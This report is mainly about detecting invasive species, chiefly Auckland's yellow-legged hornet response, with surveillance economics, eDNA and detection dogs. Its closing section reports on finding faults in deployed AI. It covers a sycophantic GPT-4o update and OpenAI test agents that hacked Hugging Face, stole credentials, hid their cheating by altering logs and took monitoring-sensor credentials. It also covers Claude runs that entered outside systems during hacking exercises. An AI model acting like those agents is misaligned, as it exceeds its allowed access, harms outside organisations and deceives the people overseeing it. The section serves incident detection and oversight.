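| 27 January 2026 | 10,270 | 45 | At least 32 |
| February 2026 | 11,060 | 49 | 51 |
| March 2026 | 15,610 | 75 | 127 |
| Spring 2026 (September onwards) | 18,200 | 77 | 133 |

These statements give the source of a few queens, but not how many were found through public reports and how many through ground searches. The first queen came from the Glenfield resident. A public notification led to the fifth, according to MPI's *Biosecurity New Zealand expands hornet search*. Staff checking trees, eaves and fence lines found two more, in nests just over 100 metres apart. MPI's *Biosecurity staff detect more hornets in Auckland* describes one nest as the size of a cricket ball and the other as the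 size of a golf ball.

MPI's broader descriptions differ on whether they emphasize ground searches or public reports. At the end of November, when teams had searched more than 2,100 properties, *Push to eliminate hornets intensifies* credited many of the nests and queens to ground searches. The following March, *New technology introduced for autumn push in hornet eradication* attributed much of the total to public reports.

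Teams searched property by property within 200 metres of each confirmed find, so one resident's report could lead a crew to several nests that no resident had seen. Those nests could be counted as either public finds or agency finds. The Spanish mosquito counts had the same ambiguity, because officials set some of their traps in response to reports through the app.

Teams found some of the nests by a third method, following workers home from bait. Crews put out saucers of sugary lure and wait for workers to come and feed. They mark a worker, often by gluing on a strip of tinsel, then note the direction in which it leaves and time how long it is away. A hornet covers about 100 metres a minute on these trips, so one that returns after three minutes probably has a nest within about 320 metres. Where many nests are close together and the flight lines cross, the team can attach a tiny radio transmitter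 to a large worker and follow it home, typically within a few hours. By February, radio tracking had led teams to ten of the nests, according to MPI's *Radio tracker use ramps up*.

Tracking makes public reports of hornets more useful. A photograph of a single worker used to show only that there was a nest somewhere within flying distance. Now, if a crew can reach the place while hornets are still feeding there, it can track them back to the nest and destroy it.

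Traps contributed little at first. In mid-November staff were checking more than 180 of them daily, but MPI's *Hornet tracking continues after Auckland detections* reports that the traps had caught no hornets. Seven queens had been confirmed by then, so watching and searching were clearly more sensitive than trapping at that stage.

### Criticism of the official response

In early November 2025, Brad Windust, a conservationist and former beekeeper, called the hornet response "hopelessly inadequate". RNZ's *Conservationist Brad Windust slams Biosecurity NZ over hornet response* (2025) reports that he thought the ministry was relying on residents and pamphlets when it needed hundreds of people searching on the ground. He launched a petition for a 30-kilometre search radius and 10,000 free traps. It gained 1,000 signatures in three days, according to the NZ Herald.

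MPI replied that public involvement was the most effective form of surveillance and that no trap existed specifically for this hornet. Within weeks, however, it had more than 120 people working on the response and was extending its searches and traps. The number of queens found then rose quickly from 10 to 27. This supports Windust's argument for more searchers but does not prove it, because, as Lester pointed out in December, the rising count could reflect better monitoring, bigger nests or more people looking. The demand for thousands more traps has less support, given the empty traps.

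Lester praised the teams but thought there were too few searchers. He also questioned the search area, because new nests in Europe can appear kilometres from the previous year's. In December, MPI extended its trapping to 11 kilometres from the first finds, up from 5.

Black (2026), a professor at Lincoln University who studies biosecurity, described official information in November and December as scant and inconsistent, and said that most of it reached people through RNZ. The ministry's website offered fact sheets, a list of finds and instructions for making a trap, which she considered helpful but not enough. She contrasted this communication with the clear and constant messages of the Covid-19 response. A petition with 2,500 signatures went to the biosecurity minister. Its supporters felt that the authorities had done too little early on.

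MPI published several statements in November. It also delivered leaflets to thousands of households and sent staff to local markets. But its national advertising campaign began only at the end of that month, about six weeks after officials removed the first nest. Even Black, who follows incursions professionally, heard about the hornet from a colleague in early November. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that the early statements weren't reaching many people.

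Black also saw signs of what she calls issue fatigue. People were concerned about the hornet, but their attention soon moved to other news, including natural disasters over the summer holidays. She based this on her own impressions of the media and conversations. Notifications kept rising, from about 6,870 at Christmas to 10,270 by late January, which suggests that at least some Aucklanders remained alert. The count does not show how many people would have recognised a hornet, though, because one household can send several notifications.

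### Helping people notice and report

People need to know what familiar species look like to notice a new one. MPI's *Keep an eye out for yellow-legged hornets* (2025) helps residents tell the hornet from the five social wasps already established in New Zealand by its size and nest. The hornet is 2 to 3 centimetres long, while the wasps are 11 to 16 millimetres. Hornets wrap their nest cells in an outer shell, whereas paper wasps leave theirs open. German and common wasps build nests that look much like a hornet's, but usually underground.

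Beekeepers are especially useful observers because yellow-legged hornets come to their hives. *NZ may be winning the fight against the invasive yellow-legged hornet* (Lester, 2026) reports that beekeepers were monitoring more than 575 apiaries around Auckland by April 2026. These ordinary hives work like the sentinel hives Australia keeps at its ports, but they are spread over a whole region.

The next obstacle is knowing whom to tell. New Zealand has one hotline for all exotic pests and diseases, along with an email address and an online form, and MPI repeated all three in its statements. With a single number, residents don't have to work out whether to report an insect to the council, the conservation department or the ministry.

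New Zealand also makes reporting a legal duty. Under the Biosecurity Act 1993, anyone who finds what appears to be an organism not normally seen in the country must inform the ministry as soon as practicable. European Union law likewise requires members of the public as well as professional growers to notify the authorities if they suspect a quarantine pest, and people in Queensland must report suspected fire ants within 24 hours.

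A legal duty to report cannot help people notice an insect or recognise it, so a resident who mistakes a hornet for a large wasp will still not report it. The duty probably matters most for growers and beekeepers, who are likely to recognise a serious pest but may lose money if officials then restrict movements or destroy stock. For them, a penalty for not reporting works better alongside compensation for losses, which the New Zealand Act also provides in some circumstances. The public's large share of detections in New Zealand is weak evidence that the duty works, because the country also encourages reporting through schools and publicity.

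### Sorting thousands of reports

In the United Kingdom, where yellow-legged hornets repeatedly arrive from continental Europe, people sent nearly 30,000 reports through a mobile app in 2024. About 70 were credible, or one in 430, and these led teams to 24 nests, according to the government's Animal and Plant Health Agency (APHA) in *Yellow-legged hornet monitoring and eradication in the UK* (2025).

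In the British system, staff at the Centre for Ecology and Hydrology, a research institute, review reports first. Credible reports with a photograph go to APHA's National Bee Unit, whose inspectors investigate. Credible reports without one go to coordinators at the British Beekeepers Association, who ask local volunteers to check them.

With 30,000 reports, staff can handle the mistaken ones only if a quick first check dismisses nearly all of them. If assessing a report on a screen takes three minutes, checking them all takes 1,500 hours, or about 60 hours for each nest found. Visiting every address for an hour would take 20 times as long.

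Agencies can reduce the burden by asking for better evidence. MPI urged people to report only if they had a specimen, a clear photograph or the location of a possible nest. In Northern Ireland, officials can't verify a sighting without a photograph, according to 4ni's *DAERA Renews Public Vigilance Appeal Over Asian Hornet Sightings* (2026). But many people can't take out a phone before the hornet flies off, so a strict rule discards some true sightings. Sending reports that lack photographs to volunteers, as Britain does, keeps those sightings without using inspectors' time.

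Photographs can mislead too. In November 2025, people in New Zealand copied published pictures of the hornet and posted them on social media as new finds, some supposedly from other regions (KVH's *Yellow-legged hornet* (2025)). MPI decided it could no longer confirm a hornet from a photograph alone and sent staff to collect specimens. A fake report from a distant region can be expensive because a real hornet there would mean the search area was wrong.

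Misidentification also harms other insects. Officials in Northern Ireland asked residents to consult identification guides and avoid catching or killing other pollinators unnecessarily. If a campaign frightens people into swatting every large insect, counts of notifications will not include that harm.

Software can do some of the sorting. In Auckland, teams tested cameras from the University of Exeter that use image recognition to tell hornets from wasps at bait stations, so that staff did not have to watch them. iNaturalist uses similar technology to suggest a species for users' photographs, and other users then confirm or correct the name. By default, its suggestions favour species already known from the area. This improves accuracy for everyday sightings but makes the software less likely to suggest a new arrival, which has no local records.

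Once the species in a photograph is correctly identified, an automatic system can alert the authorities. The Atlas of Living Australia, a national database of wildlife records, compares new records with lists of unwanted species and notifies biosecurity officers of any match. This picks up sightings from people who upload a picture out of curiosity and wouldn't think to call a hotline. However, an alert based on a list would have missed the *Caulerpa* seaweed at Great Barrier Island unless the right species was already listed.

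### Species and places that people overlook

The hornet is a nearly ideal subject for public reporting because it is large, boldly marked and frightening. Caley, Welvaert and Barry (2020), in *Crowd surveillance*, estimated how likely people are to upload photographs of different insects to online portals. After adjusting for how available each species was to observers, they found that size, colour, pattern and shape strongly affected the chance of a report, as did being a pest. Distinctive species could receive enough reports for public surveillance to be useful. For many small, plain insects that agencies rank as high priorities, the chance of a report was probably too low to help unless the insects were already doing major harm.

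An agency can decide in advance which pests it can rely partly on the public to detect. The polyphagous shot hole borer is a poor candidate because it is a tiny beetle that lives inside trees, so publicity will not help people see it. For such species, a poster showing the damage may be more useful than one showing the insect.

Whether the public notices a new species depends on where it arrives as well as what it looks like. APHA's *Every sighting matters!* (2026) describes modelling in which prompt public reporting was among the most important factors in whether teams could find and eradicate hornets. If nests multiply beyond the number that inspectors can trace, the chance of eradication falls sharply. The model also indicated that hornets might establish unnoticed in regions where the habitat suits them but few people live, including parts of Wales. The last row of the table at the start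 of this section shows the same effect on a small scale.

Mistaken reports are useful because they show where people are looking. Hundreds of pictures of ordinary wasps and none of hornets mean that many people in a district were looking, but a lack of any reports may mean that nobody was. RNZ (2026) reported in January that notifications had come from across New Zealand, with no confirmed hornet outside northern Auckland. MPI took this vigilance as grounds for confidence that the hornets had not spread elsewhere. The argument is reasonable for towns with plenty of reports but weak for the empty country between them.

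Records of similar species can help estimate the chance that an invasive species is present but unreported. Suppose residents of a town report 20% of the nests of a wasp that is about as conspicuous as an invasive hornet. If each hornet nest has the same independent chance of being reported, the chance that five nests would all go unreported is 0.8^5, or 33%. With ten nests, it would be 11%. This assumes that people notice and report the two species equally readily, but after a national campaign about hornets, they may well report hornets more readily than any wasp.

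Scientists at New Zealand's Bioeconomy Science Institute are using the hornet notifications in models, and one of their projects aims to identify where in Auckland hornets are most likely to remain. Another project will design communication for Māori communities, according to the New Zealand Government's *New research to support yellow-legged hornet response* (2026). A general campaign can fail to reach some groups, which leaves gaps in surveillance where they live.

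### No hornets since April

Nobody has found a hornet in Auckland since early April 2026, according to MPI's *Situation update* from the southern spring. By then, the response had destroyed 77 queens and 133 nests. New Zealand Geographic puts the cost of the response at $14 million, or roughly NZ$105,000 per nest.

The public reported much less over the winter. Notifications rose by about 3,400 between Christmas and 27 January, but by only about 350 between late June and the spring update. A fall was to be expected, because hornet queens hibernate in winter and there are fewer insects of any kind to report. With fewer reports, the winter months without a find are weaker evidence of absence than the same number of summer months.

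Nobody knows how many queens mated before crews destroyed their nests, so nobody knows how many might have survived. In Britain, about 10% of young queens survive the winter. If ten mated queens had escaped in Auckland, each with a 10% chance of survival, there would be a 65% probability that at least one lived until spring. Ken Brown, a beekeeper on the response team, fears that survival could be much higher in Auckland's milder climate.

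Search teams and traps returned in large numbers in September, when surviving queens would begin building nests. Officials have also begun testing Auckland's waterways for hornet DNA, the first time New Zealand has used environmental DNA in a response to an insect (Ilanko, *Using DNA clues to trace invasive hornets*, 2026). Under international standards, the country can declare eradication after two years of surveillance without finding a hornet (New Zealand Government, *Hornets’ eradication response enters crucial phase*, 2026). Majorca, which Lester describes as the only place to have eradicated this species, recorded no hornets for three years.

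One season without a confirmed sighting would not be enough to show that the hornet is gone, because the founding queen's nest went unnoticed for a whole season in a populated suburb. Residents are far more likely to recognise the hornet now than they were then, when they had not heard of it. But the agency has to keep them looking for two more years, and if the eradication has worked, every report in that time will be mistaken.

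## Dividing a budget between methods

The response to the hornet in Auckland combined several methods against a known species. But agencies have to set their surveillance budgets, and divide them between places and methods, before they know which species will arrive.

More surveillance costs more every year, but it finds incursions while they are smaller, cheaper to remove and less harmful. Economists therefore look for the budget that minimises the total cost of surveillance, eradication and damage. Below that budget, an extra dollar of surveillance saves more than a dollar in other costs. As Epanchin-Niell (2020) explains in *Bioeconomic modeling for decision-support*, surveys for early detection have little economic value if finding the pest would not change the response.

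### How many traps to set

*Optimal surveillance and eradication of invasive species in heterogeneous landscapes* (Epanchin-Niell, Haight and colleagues, 2012) models species that keep arriving at unknown times and places. In the model, managers could greatly reduce costs by accounting for how arrival rates and sampling costs differ between places.

Epanchin-Niell, Brockerhoff and colleagues (2013), in *Designing cost-efficient surveillance strategies for early detection of invasive species*, extended the approach to bark beetles and wood borers in New Zealand, which then had no trapping programme for them. The journal version, *Designing cost-efficient surveillance for early detection and control of multiple biological invaders* (2014), reports the same main results. The model's inputs, in 2011 US dollars, were:

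- **Arrival rate:** 0.065 new species a year, or about one every 15 years. Almost half enter through Auckland.
- **Growth:** each population spreads slowly at first, then speeds up towards 10 or 50 kilometres a year.
- **Damage:** 80% of species do little harm. The worst 5% for forestry halve the value of timber harvests, and the worst 5% for cities affect a fifth of urban trees, at $2,283 per tree.
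- **Survey cost and sensitivity:** a trap costs $328 to $633 a year and has a 60% chance of detecting a population that surrounds it.
- **Eradication:** costs come from 25 past campaigns and success rates from 34, of which 13 succeeded.
- **Background detection:** without traps, someone finds every population after the same fixed number of years.

The chance that traps detect a population in a given year is

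1 - e^(-day)

where d is the number of traps per square kilometre, a is the infested area in square kilometres and y is the trap's sensitivity. According to the model's growth formula, a slower-spreading pest covers about 5 hectares after four years, 59 after five and 2,100 after seven. With 64 traps per square kilometre, the chance of detection in the fourth year is 87%. With 0.12 traps per square kilometre, it is below 1% in the fourth year but reaches 78% in the seventh.

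Even a few traps can therefore prevent some very large infestations. The table shows the results for different numbers of traps when the model places them where they do the most good. The last column, calculated from the study's totals, divides the extra savings in damage and eradication costs by the extra spending, both compared with the row above.

| Traps each year | Cost of a 30-year programme | Net benefit | Savings per extra dollar |
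|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0.7 million | $82 million | $113 |
| 200 | $1.7 million | $142 million | $64 |
| 400 | $2.6 million | $178 million | $42 |
| 1,000 | $5.6 million | $227 million | $17 |
| 10,185 (the optimum) | $54.2 million | $300 million | $2.50 |

The optimal programme reduces total costs by 39%, from $776 million to $476 million, with future costs discounted at 5% a year. But a programme of 1,000 traps gives three-quarters of the net benefit for about a tenth of the money, so an agency that can't afford the optimum still has good reason to set some traps.

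The optimal density is 64 traps per square kilometre at the port of Tauranga, 31 at Auckland, and 6 to 7 each at Wellington and Christchurch. Tauranga receives fewer pests than Auckland, but they arrive in a much smaller area, so each trap there protects more.

The benefit is an average over very different outcomes. The model predicts only about two new species in 30 years, and the chance that at least one is in the worst class for timber or urban trees is about 17%. Much of the average benefit therefore comes from preventing a disaster that probably won't happen, as with insurance.

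### How far to trust the optimum

Trapping had a positive net benefit for every set of inputs that Epanchin-Niell and colleagues tested. The best programme always had more than 1,000 traps, though the exact number is much less certain. In *Optimal allocation of resources among general and species-specific tools*, Nguyen, Chu and colleagues (2024) extended the model to compare two kinds of trap. General traps attract many wood-boring insects but have a sensitivity of only 15%. Specialised traps have a sensitivity of 80% but catch only 5% of the species, all of them highly damaging.

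Across the four ports, total expected costs were $8.2 billion without traps, $5.3 billion with specialised traps alone, $1.5 billion with general traps alone and $1.4 billion with both. Catching a wide range of species mattered more than detecting particular species reliably, because nobody knows which species will arrive next. This result depends on general traps being able to catch the most damaging species. If they can't, specialised traps become more valuable.

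The best programme using only general traps had about 113,000 of them, 11 times as many as in the earlier study, although the arrival rate was the same in both. Nguyen and colleagues assumed less sensitive traps and more high-damage species, and their estimate of losses without trapping was about ten times as high. In Tauranga, their best programme would place one trap every 38 metres. Traps that close together might compete for the same insects, but Nguyen and colleagues modelled them as independent.

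Both studies place traps most densely in Tauranga, so they are better guides to where to put traps than to how many to buy. They also keep the number of traps constant from year to year. *The economic benefit of time-varying surveillance effort for invasive species management* questions this assumption and calculates policies in which effort changes over time. A new programme has reason to spend more at first because it also has to find populations that arrived before anyone set traps.

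### Where nobody else would look

The background detection rate can matter as much as the arrival rate. Suppose a survey has a 30% chance of detecting an incursion each year. In a suburb where residents notice half of all incursions within a year, the survey raises the yearly chance of detection from 50% to 65% (1 - 0.5 × 0.7). On a remote coast where people notice only 5%, it raises the chance from 5% to about 34% (1 - 0.95 × 0.7).

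| | Suburb | Remote coast |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of detection without the survey | 50% | 5% |
| Yearly chance with the survey | 65% | 34% |
| Average time to detection without the survey | 2 years | 20 years |
| Average time with the survey | 1.5 years | 3 years |

The survey adds about twice as many percentage points on the coast as in the suburb, but it brings detection forward by about 17 years on the coast and six months in the suburb. The 17-year figure is too high for most species, because people become more likely to notice a population as it spreads, though by then it may be too large to remove.

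The benefit of a survey also depends on how likely the species is to arrive. If the yearly chance of arrival is 10% in the suburb and 1% on the coast, each year of surveying prevents an average of about 0.05 years of undetected spread in the suburb and 0.17 years on the coast. The coast is then the better place to survey unless the work costs almost four times as much there or the species would do much less harm.

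The New Zealand model could not show this effect directly because it gave every population the same fixed time to discovery. *Public Contributions to Early Detection of New Invasive Pests* reports that the background rate was an important factor in the best level of spending in tests in the 2014 version. Epanchin-Niell later built a planning tool for the US Department of Agriculture in which the probability of public detection grows with the infested area.

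She illustrated the tool with three invented pests and four sites. Two of the sites had equally high damage and arrival rates. The public had a 40% to 50% chance each year of noticing a population covering one square kilometre at the first of these sites, but only a 5% to 10% chance at the second. For all three pests, the tool gave most money to the site where the public was less likely to notice.

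An agency can divide a fixed budget by allocating it in small amounts, each to the method where it will prevent the largest losses. For example, an agency might have $400,000 to spend on port traps and lake sampling. Each successive $100,000 spent on port traps would prevent losses of $900,000, $500,000, $300,000 and then $150,000. For lake sampling, the first three amounts would prevent losses of $600,000, $350,000 and $200,000. The agency should spend $200,000 on each method, which would prevent $2.35 million in losses. Spending the whole budget on port traps, where the first $100,000 prevents more than it would in lake sampling, would prevent only $1.85 million.

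This method needs care when two funded measures can detect the same incursion. For example, a publicity campaign raises the background detection rate, so the agency should recalculate the value of traps in that area before buying more.

### Environmental DNA and nets

To compare two methods fairly, an agency needs to know how much each costs to reach the same chance of detection. A method with cheap samples can still cost more overall if a survey needs dozens of them.

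Morris, Beesley and colleagues (2024), in *Active eDNA Is More Cost-Effective Than Fyke Nets or Passive eDNA Collection*, compared the cost of three methods for detecting the pearl cichlid, an aggressive fish invading an urban river in south-western Australia. They estimated how many samples each method needed for more than a 95% chance of detection at a site, then multiplied that number by the cost per sample. Active eDNA sampling, in which crews filter water, was the most cost-effective. Fyke nets, long funnel-shaped traps, were a close second. Passive eDNA sampling, in which material left in the water collects DNA, was much less cost-effective than either.

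eDNA did much worse in a study of the alewife, a plankton-eating fish that is native to the Atlantic coast of North America and invasive around the Great Lakes. Dougherty, MacDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring a keystone species (Alosa pseudoharengus) with environmental effects*, compared eDNA with a purse seine, a net that encircles fish, and with a new indirect method. Alewives eat the largest animals in the plankton, so the team towed a fine net through each lake and measured what remained. A short average length suggested that alewives were present.

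| Method | Cost for 100 lakes | Staff hours for 100 lakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton length | $5,000 | 148 | Classified all 30 lakes correctly |
| Purse seine | $15,800 | 933 | Caught alewives in every sampled lake thought to contain them |
| eDNA, ten samples per lake | $54,200 | 690 | Detected alewives in four of seven occupied lakes |

Dougherty and colleagues put the cost of eDNA at about $146,500, but they counted each lake's labour ten times, once for every sample. Counting it once gives the $54,200 in the table, which still makes eDNA the most expensive method. Even if labour fell in proportion to the number of samples, eDNA would cost less than netting only if each lake had just one or two samples.

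The plankton method would probably be less accurate in other lakes. The team chose the dividing line of 0.415 millimetres after measuring these same lakes, and the closest lakes on either side averaged 0.405 and 0.423 millimetres. Other predators and warm water can also make plankton smaller. The team recommends netting any lake with a borderline result, which would raise the cost to about $8,200 per 100 lakes. The method might also miss alewives that arrived too recently to have changed the plankton enough.

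### What decides the comparison

The two fish studies may have differed partly because of how much DNA reached the laboratory. Each alewife sample contained 355 millilitres of water, so all ten together held less than one five-litre sample from the Montana trout streams. The three lakes where eDNA failed also had the lowest alewife densities of the seven. Each sample cost $43 before labour, and about $40 of that went on laboratory fees that did not depend on volume. Filtering more water might therefore have improved detection at little extra cost.

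Alewives are unusually easy to net because they rise towards the surface at night and gather around lights. eDNA has a greater advantage with species that avoid nets or live where crews can't use them.

An agency should also include the cost of checking eDNA positives, which netting largely avoids because a netted fish needs little further checking. If 0.5% of 1,000 samples were false positives and each cost $10,000 to investigate, the checks would add $50,000 and almost double the eDNA bill in the alewife study.

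### Detection dogs for zebra mussels

Dogs already inspect boats for adult zebra mussels in the United States. Whitehead, Matheus and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing early detection technologies for Dreissena polymorpha (Pallas, 1771)*, trained six dogs to smell the mussel's microscopic larvae in water samples. A machine released scents through three ports, and each dog kept its nose in the port it thought carried the larvae.

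eDNA had a detection limit of 16.5 larvae per millilitre of concentrated sample. Four dogs needed more than 120, one needed about 19 and the best needed fewer than one. The limits are not strictly comparable, because the researchers required 95% detection for eDNA and 75% for the dogs. The dogs had also trained for only two weeks, so they might improve.

Five of the dogs were then tested blind on water from ten Texas lakes. Their results matched the eDNA results for nine. Both methods detected mussels in six of the seven lakes with official records of them, while microscopy found larvae in five. Both were also positive for Lake Alan Henry, which had no official record. This evidence was weak because only one of 18 DNA reactions was positive and the dogs later learned easily to ignore that lake's water. At another lake with no record, only the dogs responded. They may have detected mussels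 that the other methods missed, or reacted to an unfamiliar smell.

Whitehead and colleagues argue that eDNA may be cheaper than dogs for routine monitoring because dogs need food, housing and veterinary care every day, but they did not measure costs. Dogs are better at a boat ramp, where inspectors need an answer before the boat enters the water. An agency could also use dogs to screen many lakes quickly and then send samples from the suspicious lakes for DNA tests.

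Satellite images can cover even more ground. Larson and colleagues give a price of $17 to $58 per square kilometre for images with 30-centimetre resolution, with a minimum order of 100 square kilometres. Images of spruce forests showed damage from an invasive scale insect in 2009, a year before anyone reported it. But the insect had to damage the trees first, so satellites may be of little use for detecting very small populations.

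### Fire ants and the value of public reports

Since 2001, Queensland has been trying to eradicate red imported fire ants, an aggressive South American species with a painful sting. *Public Contributions to Early Detection of New Invasive Pests* cites an estimate from Cacho and colleagues (2012) and Hester and Cacho (2017) that $1 million of public engagement there achieved a level of detection that would have required $60 million of active surveillance.

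The estimate is a replacement cost, meaning the price of getting the same result another way. It does not show that Queensland saved $59 million, because the government might never have paid for that much searching. Suppose each $1 million of searching finds 5% of the remaining nests. Then $60 million of searching would find 95% of the nests, but the first $14 million would find half. An agency without public help might reasonably stop there and accept a lower detection rate.

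The ratio is also an average. A second million dollars would probably achieve less, because residents learn from the first leaflet that the ants exist but may learn nothing new from the tenth. Public reporting also requires staff to answer calls and check mistaken reports, and residents spend time looking. If the $1 million covers only publicity, the true ratio is lower.

Fire ants are also well suited to public reporting because they sting people, nest in lawns and parks, and were already known to Queensland residents. The estimate is for a search for a known pest, so it doesn't show how well the same money would work for the first detection of an unfamiliar one. It is good evidence that a campaign against a conspicuous pest should include public engagement, but agencies should not apply the 60-to-1 ratio to other species.

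### The methods side by side

The sensitivities below come from different species and use different measures, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Best target | Sensitivity | Cost | Delay | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour surveys | Many marine species around ports | Good for common species, poor for very rare ones | A team for three or four days per visit at one port | Up to six months between visits, plus identification | Arrivals outside the listed sites |
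| Tree inspections near ports | Insects and diseases with visible signs | Unknown for recent arrivals | About NZ$160 per inspection | Until signs appear and an inspector visits | Pests inside wood or high in the crown |
| Lure traps | Species with a strong lure | 19% to 51% a month for each male fruit fly, in a simulation | US$23 to $32 per trap for 30 days | About two weeks between checks | No good lure, or only females present |
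| Sentinel plants and hives | Pests of a chosen host, including unknown pests | Usually unknown, and low with few hosts | Low where the hosts already exist | Often years after arrival | Too few hosts, or hosts in the wrong place |
| eDNA test for one species | A known aquatic species | 8% to 19% per sample for mussel DNA in one reservoir | About US$43 per sample plus labour | Days to weeks | DNA without a live animal, or too little DNA |
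| Metabarcoding | Many species at once | Varies widely between species | Sequencing and specialist analysis | Laboratory time, plus checks on unfamiliar species | Species missing from the reference library |
| Detection dogs | A scent they have learned | Nearly 400-fold difference between dogs | Training and daily care | Almost none | False alerts to unfamiliar smells |
| Satellite images | Damage over large areas | Low for small populations | US$17 to $58 per square kilometre at high resolution | Until damage is visible from above | Pests that have not yet caused visible damage |
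| Public reports | Large, distinctive species near people | 47% of the Spanish municipalities where traps caught tiger mosquitoes in 2015 | Publicity and sorting, with about 430 hornet reports for each credible one in Britain | Until someone notices, often years | Small or hidden species, and places with few people |

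## How problems in deployed AI systems are found now

Developers test AI models before releasing them, but some faults appear only when many people use a model in ways the testers never tried. People can also misuse a model that works as intended. As with new pests, people find some of these problems through planned searches and others by chance.

| Route | What the observer can see | Who usually hears first |
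|---|---|---|
| Developer's monitoring | Activity on the developer's own systems | The developer's staff |
| Outside testers | The model's behaviour in their tests, and any records the developer shares | The developer |
| Users and journalists | Their own conversations with the model | The developer, or the public through social media and news |
| Employees | Internal records and decisions | Managers, regulators or the press |
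| Decoy systems | Attacks on the decoy | The researchers who run it |
| Incident databases | Problems that somebody has already reported | Readers of the database |

Honeypots are decoy computers that security researchers put online to attract attackers. They have no legitimate users, so almost any attempt to log in is suspicious. Researchers can check the attacker's commands for signs of an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser. Like a sentinel hive, a honeypot detects only what comes to it. Researchers also can't see the agent's instructions, so they may not be able to tell which model it runs on or who is responsible.

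### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this version got through the company's checks.

OpenAI's automated tests of the updated model's behaviour gave generally good results, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions,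 and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check for flattery. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and it thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. It then judged the result partly by whether users approved, so a preference for flattery could have affected both the training and the trial.

After the release, OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use and feedback. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that something was wrong. That night, about three days after the rollout began, staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

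Users complained about the tone of a ChatGPT update before OpenAI withdrew it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, had already heard from several journalists who wanted to cover the problem. OpenAI's account combines user feedback with other signals, so it doesn't show how much the complaints sped up the fix.

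OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and so had not announced the update in advance, but users still complained. Many people encountered the sycophancy in ordinary conversation and could recognise it without training. The public would find it much harder to detect a model that gave slightly worse medical advice to one user in 10,000, because hardly any of those users would have a better answer to compare it with.

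### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI never intended to release. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products. The case affected systems outside the company, although it wasn't a failure of an ordinary released product.

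OpenAI's technical report, published in August, makes it possible to compare what the agents did with what people noticed at the time.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software, then reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access |
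| 26 and 27 June | Took administrator control of the server | A security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 4 and 5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | After another alert, staff found the takeover and shut the server down, but testing resumed on 7 July |
| 8 to 13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July |
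| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | A third alert led staff to investigate, and they found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

About eight weeks passed between the internal team's observation in late May and the link to Hugging Face on 20 July. The first security alert came two weeks before the intrusion began, so OpenAI's monitoring was sensitive enough to provide a warning. In June, staff traced the activity to the right test and the message board. But in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its importance. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

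Unauthorised hacking is hard to recognise during a test of hacking ability, because an agent that scans a network may appear to be doing what the testers asked. OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge activity that agents had only recently begun to show, without anything like the catalogue of native species that Barrow Island's biologists could check their finds against.

Hugging Face found the intrusion on its own systems but reported on 16 July that the model behind it was still unknown (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI found stolen login credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigation also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Linking the intrusion to OpenAI's agents required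 records from both companies.

In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The team did discover the activity on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face detected and announced the break-in first. A study of who finds AI incidents could credit either the developer or the victim with finding this one, depending on which event it counted as the discovery.

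The agents also made detection harder in a way that insects do not. OpenAI says they sometimes tried to erase or alter records to hide that they had cheated on the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they obtained credentials for sensors in the company's security monitoring tool. The agents wrote very openly about their attempts at deception in their reasoning, so people who read it could find those attempts, but one that did not appear there would be easier to miss.

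OpenAI later ran its products' automatic review system on records of the incident, and the system flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. This suggests the system would have helped if it had been running. But the test used a known case, so it doesn't show how often the system raises false alarms or whether it would recognise a new kind of misbehaviour.

### A search through old test runs

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The review began on 23 July. Staff found suspicious runs the same day and stopped all cybersecurity tests. By the next day they had identified three incidents in which Claude had entered the real systems of outside organisations.

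The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. In each, Claude was taking part in a hacking exercise that Anthropic ran with an outside company, Irregular. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, it obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data.

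The earliest incidents happened in April, at least 12 weeks before anyone at Anthropic noticed them. Neither company had properly checked that the test environments were sealed, and nobody was monitoring the logs in real time. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before publishing its account, and neither had detected the activity.

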